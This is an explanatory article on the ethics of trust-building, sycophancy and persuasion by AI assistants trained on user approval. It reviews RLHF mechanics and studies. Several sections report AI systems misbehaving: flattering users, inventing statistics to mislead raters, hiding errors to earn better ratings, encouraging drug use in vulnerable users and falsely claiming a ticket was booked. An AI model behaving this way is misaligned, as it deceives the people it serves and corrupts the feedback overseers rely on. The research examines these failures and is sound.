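# The ethics of trust-building and persuasion by AI systems optimised for user approval

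## What do trust, persuasion and optimising for approval mean?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and give advice in ordinary language. Their developers train them partly on signs of approval, such as which of two answers a person preferred, whether a user pressed the thumbs-up button, and whether people came back. A system trained this way learns what makes people like an answer, and much of that also makes them trust its source. The ethics of trust-building and persuasion by such systems concerns when this influence is acceptable, when it wrongs the user, and what the companies owe to people who have come to depend on their systems. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists write about the subject but use its main terms differently.

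Suppose a man tells an assistant that he plans to put his savings into a café on a street where two cafés closed last year, and asks what it thinks. The assistant replies that the plan is bold and well thought through, compliments his eye for a location and offers to draft a menu. He is pleased. A week later he asks the assistant whether to sign the lease, and this time he doesn't show the figures to anyone else.

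To inform him, the assistant would have given him facts, such as typical rents and the takings of the cafés that failed, and left the conclusion to him. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication. It counts as rational persuasion when it works through reasons the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute its exact definition and whether a system without clear intentions can manipulate anyone. Coercion changes a person's options, usually with a threat, and mostly leaves their reasoning alone. The assistant's praise is hard to classify because it had the form of an assessment and made him surer of his plan, but contained nothing he could check.

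Being persuaded is also different from acting on advice. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) define persuasion as a change of attitude that follows from a communication, and reliance as following the advice in a decision. They gave 407 people a made-up story in which a city needed flood barriers and a panel of experts recommended setting aside money for the risks. An assistant then argued against the experts. In every version of the experiment, most of the people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it. Changing the assistant's manner affected how much people's confidence in the experts changed, but had no detectable effect on their decisions. A study that measures only opinions can therefore miss what people do.

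### Trust and reliance

Philosophers use "reliance" a little more broadly than psychologists do, to mean planning on something happening, as when someone relies on an alarm clock. The man with the café plan certainly relied on the assistant. Whether he also trusted it depends on what he thought it was doing for him.

Most of the modern debate about trust starts from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier argues that trusting someone means relying on their good will, whereas mere reliance can be based on their habits, fears or self-interest. In one of her examples, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Her other example is a shopkeeper. Customers can rely on his concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and they can also trust him to want them unharmed,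 at least while this doesn't interfere with profit. The shopkeeper example applies almost unchanged to a company that sells an AI assistant.

Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Textbooks often shorten this to the claim that trust can be betrayed, while reliance can only be disappointed. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a philosophical paper on Baier's sentence, emphasises the middle term, "let down". A goalkeeper whose defender leaves the near post open feels let down rather than betrayed, and so does a climber whose partner drops the rope. On this view, betrayal belongs to relationships that depend on loyalty. That seems right, and it means that a user misled by an assistant can complain of being let down without having to claim betrayal. The charge of betrayal comes closer to fitting a companion app that professes devotion.

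According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, most philosophers accept that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. One candidate is good will, but people trust strangers without presuming it. Russell Hardin proposed self-interest instead. On his account, trustworthy people want to keep the relationship going, so they treat the other party's interests as part of their own. The entry gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. The objection bears on any assistant whose training rewards return visits, because such an assistant could keep users coming back while neglecting whatever they cannot see.

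A more recent family of theories fits advice better. In these theories, trusting someone means relying on them in the belief that they will treat that reliance as a reason and respond to it properly, which is more than expecting them to perform. Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness consists of the qualities in the other party that make trust well placed. Many honest strangers have these qualities although no one trusts them, and people do trust swindlers, who lack them.

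### Can anyone trust a machine?

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people cannot trust AI, or at least cannot do so correctly. He criticises a European Commission expert group that had called for trustworthy AI and included the technology itself among the things to be trusted. Ryan lists five marks of trust between people: the person trusting has confidence in the other, believes the other competent, is vulnerable to what the other does, may feel betrayed, and ascribes to the other a suitable motive, either good will or a sense of what they ought to do. He argues that AI can meet the first three conditions but fails on betrayal and motive, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. On his account, people can only rely on AI, which means predicting that it will perform. He also worries that calling a machine trustworthy draws responsibility away from the people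 who build and use it.

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that people can trust objects, in the sense that they stop asking whether the objects will do their job. A climber who trusts a rope stops thinking about its strength, and most people treat their online calendar the same way. When such a thing fails, people feel something sharper than disappointment, which Nguyen compares to feeling betrayed by one's own memory or shaking hands. He rejects the objection that this anger is really at the manufacturer. A climber wondering about an old rope is not wondering about the maker's intentions, he argues, and the builders of machine-learning systems often do not understand what they have built. He presents unquestioning trust as one form of trust, alongside the kind Baier described.

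Ryan and the defenders of machine trust disagree mainly about agency, and being artificial does not settle whether something is an agent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes the philosopher Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that machinery can be relied on, but "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". It is an open question whether a present-day assistant can treat someone's dependence on it as a reason to act, or only produces text that sounds as if it does.

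The answer matters less than it might seem, because the man with the café plan can believe that the assistant is looking out for him whether or not anything in the machine makes that belief true. If Ryan is right, his trust is misplaced every time, and a company that encourages it is encouraging a mistake. On Nguyen's account, the important moment is when he stopped showing the figures to other people. On either view, the company itself is an agent that can keep or break its commitments.

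### Trust cues

People cannot see trustworthiness directly. They judge it from signs, and Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, set out a model of how they do it, called MATCH. The process starts with the qualities that would justify trust in an AI model:

- ability, or what the model can do;
- benevolence of intention, or what its makers built it for;
- integrity of process, or whether it reaches its answers in a suitable way.

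Users can judge these qualities only from the system's answers, what it discloses about how it works, and how it interacts with them. Anything in these that contributes to a judgement of trust is a trust cue. Users process a cue either systematically, by examining the evidence, or with a rule of thumb such as "experts approved it, so it is sound". They use rules of thumb when they lack the knowledge or motivation to examine the evidence, which is true of most people who ask for advice.

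The cues people use to judge an AI system may not reflect its quality. Liao and Sundar imagine a symptom-checking app that patients trust largely for its sleek design and chatbot interface, which have no bearing on its diagnoses. They also cite evidence that people take an AI system's agreement with their own judgement as a sign of its ability. This can be a fair test for an expert, but it is circular for a novice, whose own judgement is unreliable. An assistant that tends to agree will therefore seem most capable to the people least able to check its answers.

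Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted when the makers use it truthfully, it reflects one of the underlying qualities, and it leads the intended users to about the right amount of trust. Drawing on the theory of costly signals, they also recommend that an industry favour cues that are hard to produce, such as an outside certification or a record of audits, because a poor product cannot easily obtain them. Praise does badly by this standard because an assistant can compliment a bad café plan as easily as a good one. References look harder to produce than they are, since, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes from earlier research, citations can increase trust even when they give weak support.

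MATCH is a conceptual model and its app is hypothetical, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows the separation in experiments. In one experiment, students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt sure of. The table shows the share of students who gave up their correct answer.

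| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

People learned whom to listen to when they got feedback, but without it the adviser's record made no statistically significant difference. In the earlier conversations without feedback, an adviser who disagreed with the students still won them over more often when it was right (81% of the time) than when it was wrong (48%). They resisted many of the bad arguments but didn't hold them against the adviser afterwards. Across the experiments, reliance mostly began high and fell only when people saw evidence of error, so an assistant may need to avoid losing trust more than it needs to earn it. The man asking about a café gets his feedback a year later, if at all, and by then he could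 blame a bad result on something other than the advice, such as the weather.

### Optimising for approval

An approval-optimised system is an AI system whose training rewards answers that people rate highly, choose or return to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers pay raters to compare answers, build a second program (a reward model) that predicts which answers people will prefer, and adjust the assistant until its answers score well. Ordinary users show approval or disapproval when they click thumbs up or thumbs down. Developers can also use a less direct signal, continued use, by comparing two versions of an assistant and keeping the one that people go on using.

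Optimising for approval is not sinister in itself, because people often prefer correct and useful answers. When they can tell the difference, their approval is a reasonable guide to quality. Problems arise when they cannot tell, or when they would rather hear something else. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained of its extravagant praise. The company partly blamed a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

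Researchers call the resulting fault sycophancy, which means fitting answers to what the user wants to hear at the expense of what is accurate or warranted. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) classifies sycophancy according to whether the assistant goes along with a factual claim, an evaluation or a feeling. The café reply is mainly about an evaluation. It need not contain any false statement of fact, which distinguishes sycophancy from hallucination, the production of made-up facts. The paper also contrasts AI sycophancy with the human kind, in which people flatter deliberately to get something. An assistant's flattery results from its training data and objectives. It mostly responds to what the user has just said, usually with no third party present to question it.

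### Built to persuade, or built to please

Writers on AI influence often fail to distinguish systems built to persuade from systems built to please, which work quite differently. A system built to persuade has a position that somebody gave it. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer as effectively as possible and allowed it to make things up. Systems built to please have no assigned position, so the one that called the café plan bold might have praised a decision to keep the savings in the bank as wise. One rough test is to reverse the user's opinion and see whether the answer reverses too.

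A system built to please users can persuade them as a side effect. The man became more confident in his plan and brought his next, larger question to the same system. Nobody intended that outcome, but someone chose the reward that made it likely. Most of the worry about everyday assistants concerns this kind of unintended persuasion, which is the hardest to study with the usual experiment, in which researchers tell the system which side to argue.

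Evidence from persuasion experiments applies only partly here. Jones and colleagues found that flattering the participant was the strategy most closely associated with success, but this is a correlation from conversations in which the adviser had an answer to push. Yazan and colleagues assigned warmth at random, in the form of greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question", and found that warmth alone made their assistant less persuasive than a neutral one. Warmth helped only when combined with explanations tailored to the participant's background, and even then the assistant did no better than the neutral one. People who trusted the assistant more were more readily persuaded, but the warmth had not produced that trust. This is good evidence against the idea that friendliness alone wins people over. It is weaker evidence about the effect of agreeing with people, because the assistant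 in that experiment was arguing against advice that many participants had just accepted, whereas the café assistant told a man that he was right.

Users can't easily tell these systems apart. Jones and colleagues asked participants why the always-wrong adviser had been wrong, and participants rated honest error and instructions to mislead as about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. The same assistant can also change roles. A business that licenses a model trained to please users can instruct it to recommend the business's own products, and the model then promotes them in the style that people have already learned to like.

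## How does training on approval teach a system to win trust?

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, and then learns to imitate sample answers. RLHF follows, in three steps. Suppose the café plan is one of the training prompts, and the model has produced two answers. Answer A says that the plan is sound and falsely claims that cafés do well on that street. Answer B points out that two cafés closed there last year.

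In the first step, raters choose between the two answers. In the second, the developers fit the reward model so that the difference between the answers' scores, r(A) and r(B), predicts those choices. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores predict an even split between raters, and a gap of 2 predicts that 88% of them will choose the higher-scoring answer. The score doesn't reflect why raters chose an answer, so choosing it because it seems accurate raises its score exactly as much as choosing it because it is kind.

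In the third step, the developers tune the assistant towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They need the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what the raters judged. For each prompt, the training tries to maximise:

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the new probabilities of the answers move away from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. To find the best policy (the best set of probabilities), imagine moving a sliver of probability from B to A. The average reward rises in proportion to r(A) − r(B). The penalty rises in proportion to β times the difference between ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) and ln(p(B)/p₀(B)), where p₀ is the starting probability and p the new one. At the optimum the gain and the cost are equal, which gives:

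p(A)/p(B) = p₀(A)/p₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

In other words, the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β).

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeable false answer. The reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) = 0.405. The table shows how often the tuned assistant gives the false answer, assuming A and B are the only possible answers.

| Starting share of the agreeable answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
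|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

If the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer, training with β = 1 reproduces the raters' 60–40 split. With β = 0.1, the assistant gives the majority's preferred answer 98% of the time, so the 40% of raters who wanted the truth have almost no effect on what users see. If 60% of raters had preferred the true answer, the same training would have produced it 98% of the time.

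Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to work out when training makes a model more sycophantic. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) The model agrees with a user's mistake more often after training when agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-reward ones. The change is small if the starting model almost always gives the same answer.

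However, counting how often agreement wins can be misleading, because a few corrections that nearly everyone recognises as better can outweigh many slight preferences for flattery. When the optimisation is gentle, the effect of training depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer over the correcting one. Suppose that agreeing answers win nine comparisons with 55% of the vote each and lose a tenth with 5%. The average log-odds is −0.11, so training makes agreement rarer even though it won nine of the ten comparisons.

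Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first answer. For each prompt, they scored 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. Optimising against these reward models would therefore worsen answers on about a third of the prompts and improve them on the rest.

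### Do raters prefer agreement?

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. Each feature's effect was small, at most about six percentage points.

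A second experiment tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also preferred the corrections with explanations overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

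Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Selecting the best of several answers reduced some forms, while others increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before that stage began, so RLHF can't be the only cause.

Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) judged whether each user's claim deserved agreement before they graded the answers. They examined three sets of human preferences: HH-RLHF (the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used), visitors' votes on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

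| | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak, and that it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This is evidence against the simple story that people teach models to flatter because they like flattery, but the formula amplifies even weak preferences. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, close to the 60% in the worked example. The preference also varied widely. When users made an unjustified claim about morals or a personal conflict, the margin was 23 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2 points against it in Community Alignment. The researchers did not train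 models on these datasets, so they did not measure how much of the preference would remain in a finished assistant.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person shares whatever misconception the prompt contains. The man who clicks the thumbs-up button has savings at stake and a plan to defend, while a paid rater who reads about the café has neither.

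Bhattacharjee and colleagues show how human bias can return even when developers try to avoid it by using another model as the judge. They had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model under 20 such sets of instructions and, for comparison, under 20 that rewarded the opposite of each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the original instructions and 36.9% under the opposite ones. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy. Among values picked at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

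### Answers that look right

Raters can also reward a false answer because they believe it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In one, people had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the other, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check a program and could run it on their own tests. Each group judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

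RLHF raised the rate at which people approved outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed the share of outputs that were correct. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41% of wrong outputs before RLHF and 65% after it. In the programming task, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. People had not become careless, since they spent at least as long on the outputs produced after RLHF.

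RLHF had made the wrong answers more convincing. On the reading task, the model before RLHF often contradicted itself or made up irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it argued consistently for the wrong option and supported it with invented statistics or selected quotations. On the programming task, the trained model wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests a checker was likely to try. Consistent arguments, supporting evidence and passed tests are trust cues in Liao and Sundar's sense, and training had strengthened them without improving the ability they are supposed to indicate.

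The models were small, and the programming task used a stand-in for human judgement, rewarding a program if it passed the two easiest tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often. So the fault was in the reward, and better checking would help, but for much of what people ask an assistant, nobody has a correct answer to check against.

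*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the same problem mathematically. In the model, the evaluator sees only part of what the AI system did and forms a belief about the rest. In the paper's example, an assistant installing software can respond to a failure by showing the error message or sending it where the user won't see it. A user who sees no error may assume the installation succeeded and give a higher rating, so training favours hiding errors.

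"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that when evaluators see only part of what a system does, a policy that is optimal under RLHF but not truly optimal must show at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", the system appears to perform better than it does. In "overjustification", it gives up some real performance to make a good impression, for instance by filling the screen with needless detail about its work. The proof assumes conditions favourable to RLHF, namely unlimited data and evaluators who choose fairly rationally given what they believe. The result also applies beyond software, since someone who rates a summary of ten web pages, for example, has usually not read the pages.

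*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) did not find that just any training on preferences makes a model more persuasive. The researchers began with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters whose refusals others had largely removed. They trained it on conspiracy websites, which made it willing to write persuasive texts on request, then on examples of persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs in which one argument had changed readers' minds more than the other. In the last stage, the model learned directly from these comparisons, without a separate reward model. The researchers then gave 835 Americans texts on ten political issues, either neutral ones or arguments written for them by GPT-4 or by the model at one of its three stages.

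Training on persuasive examples increased the average change in attitude by 73% over the conspiracy stage alone, a modest effect (d = 0.30, about a third of a standard deviation). The comparison stage added almost nothing (d = 0.03), and GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text. The comparisons came from the same data as the earlier examples, so the model may have had little left to learn from them, and the experiment could have missed a small effect. The results show that learning from comparisons does not by itself produce persuasive power. They do not show how rewarding a model for pleasing people affects its persuasiveness, because the experiment rewarded measured persuasiveness rather than approval.

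### Learning which users to please

Paid raters are mostly anonymous to the model, but users describe themselves, and many assistants store what they have said. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns when its reward comes from users. They took a Llama model with ordinary safety training and had other models play the users and rate the conversations. They then repeatedly retrained the Llama model on the conversations that got especially good or bad ratings.

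The experiments covered four kinds of situation in which a harmful answer could please the user. In one, a user asked a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use, hoping for encouragement. In another, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error message the user could not see. The other two involved advice about a risky action and questions about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared in all four, usually within a few rounds of training. The therapist encouraged drug use and violence. The booking assistant falsely reported that it had bought the ticket, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea.

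In these runs every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. So the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which only users whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them in their harmful plans while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

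The formula explains why a small minority is enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encouragement scores one point more than candid advice with the vulnerable 2% of users and one point less with everyone else. If a model must treat all users alike, the average gap is 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, and training nearly eliminates the encouragement. But the formula gives the best policy for each prompt separately, and the prompt includes the user's background, so a model that can tell the users apart can learn to treat them differently. For a vulnerable user the gap is +1, whatever the other 98% prefer. With β = 0.1 and even starting odds, the odds of encouragement become e^10, or about 22,000 to 1.

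In theory, even one vulnerable user in a million would be enough for a model to learn from. In practice, a model learns little from cases that rarely appear in training, but the experiment showed that 2% was enough.

The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some situations. In the booking task, it stopped the false reports of success, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. Scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity changed little or not at all after training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's.

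No real users took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues cite cost and ethics as the reasons, and argue that Wen and colleagues' results with real raters make their own more credible. Those results show that training can lead a system to mislead people, but the raters were anonymous, so the results are not evidence that a system will target vulnerable users. No one has proved that vulnerable people reward harmful answers as consistently as the simulated users did, or that a system can recognise them from what they write. A commercial system also learns from many other rewards, which might limit the effect.

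There is better evidence that assistants agree more when they know who is asking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the invented user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. This is ordinary sycophancy, far milder than what Williams and colleagues produced.

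### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of what happened when it added user approval to the rewards used to train a product with 500 million weekly users. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. What the company had seen by Sunday led it to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

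OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for an update that had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the reward based on users' clicks was only one of several changes in the update. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The resulting model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

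The formula shows how a modest new signal could have such an effect. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than an agreeable one. With β = 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, training leaves it giving the agreeable answer 5% of the time. If a second reward scores the agreeable answer 0.4 higher, the total reward favours that answer by 0.1, and its share rises to 73%. OpenAI has not published the real weights, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

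OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up clicks, which the update had trained the model to earn.

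Many users remained attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, some protested that they had lost a friend or a confidant, and within days the company gave paying subscribers access to it again. They were asking for the version that people had used since the April update ended, a few days after its release.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when users in a trial like the model. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that users come to regret, such as to sign a lease on a failing café, but it helps less when they never find out that the advice was bad.

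### Measuring sycophancy

The standard tests go back to Sharma and colleagues, who tried four on five assistants of 2023:

- They asked for comments on a text, with and without a remark that the user liked it.
- They answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- They suggested a wrong answer along with the question.
- They attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet and watched for a correction.

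All five assistants showed sycophancy. Claude 1.3, the worst case in the second test, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

Later models vary widely in how often they agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and measured rates from 0.2% to 48% when the models had no user profile. The newest of these models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already have successors. The rates averaged 34% when the user's message showed little willingness to hear disagreement and 14% when it showed a lot. The messages were written to provoke inappropriate agreement, so the results are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

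A model's sycophancy ranking can depend on the test. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compares two prominent benchmarks. SycEval, which checks whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested. ELEPHANT, which checks whether a model flatters or merely validates people who ask for personal advice, ranks it as the least. Both rankings may be right, because standing firm on facts and being frank about someone's behaviour are different skills. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim that a model is "less sycophantic" unless the developer names the behaviour it measured.

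Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers, of whom 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems and 89% that training on human preferences is its main cause. The researchers disagreed considerably about which behaviours count as sycophantic. Most recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but they were much less sure about a deferential tone.

Research has concentrated on the forms of sycophancy that are easiest to score. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with open agreement on matters of fact and only one with deference that a model conveys without explicit praise. This matters when interpreting developers' claims of progress. OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, yet on ELEPHANT the model remained substantially sycophantic when people asked for personal advice. Anthropic's published principles for Claude include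 avoiding sycophancy, and the company has also reported reductions. In its own data from real use, however, the rate was still 9% in conversations without pushback from the user and 18% in those with it.

According to Ye and colleagues, neither company's published principles clearly cover the subtler forms, such as hedging in the user's favour or leaving out the other side. Training a model to hold its position when challenged does not address these, because the user has no reason to challenge an answer that already suits him. An assistant could hold its position every time a user asked "Are you sure?" and still not mention the two cafés that closed.

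## How does an AI persuader differ from a human one in what it can do?

In typed conversations, leading AI models now change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence. It reports four experiments in which AI models and people competed to persuade 6,923 online participants in 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered all four, fixing their methods and main analyses in advance.

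In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the researchers measured every persuader's effect against that group.

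The human side had generous help, as the table shows. Effects are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues, prizes of up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
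| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Choice of issues, eight hours of paid research, prizes of up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. The researchers estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, and none was as large as the AI's.

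In the fourth experiment, human canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade participants to give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21p more after talking to Claude and about 7p more after talking to a canvasser. The difference of nearly 15p is much more certain than the threefold ratio, which is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5p and 11.6p.

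Some of the AI's lead may come from the setting. Canvassers usually work face to face, and everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than either the AI or a canvasser. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When participants got a second chance to donate, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect.

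### Speed and volume

The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters. Forty-three of them spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. But their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

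Making the AI's replies shorter and slower had a much larger effect. In the first experiment, debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

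Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between humans and AI. Slowing the AI also lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100, but lowered their sense of being understood by only 7.

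Making more claims could persuade people in several ways. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that suits a particular person. People might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, in which case the number of claims is a trust cue and their content hardly matters. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that participants were bad at spotting falsehoods. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

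A friend messaging the man with the café plan could perhaps make one good point in a minute and a half. An assistant can give him dozens of figures on rents, footfall and profit margins in a few seconds, and he might need an evening to check them.

A confident tone may also make AI more persuasive. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz for money while a persuader argued for a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with a financial incentive to succeed. Claude persuaded more people in both cases, raising their scores when it argued for right answers and lowering them when it argued for wrong ones. The researchers linked its advantage to language that expressed conviction. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the AI used fewer emphatic words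 than its human rivals, and adjusting for such words did not reduce its lead. Both results may hold, since a firm tone could matter more in a quiz with one right answer than in a long argument about policy.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another?

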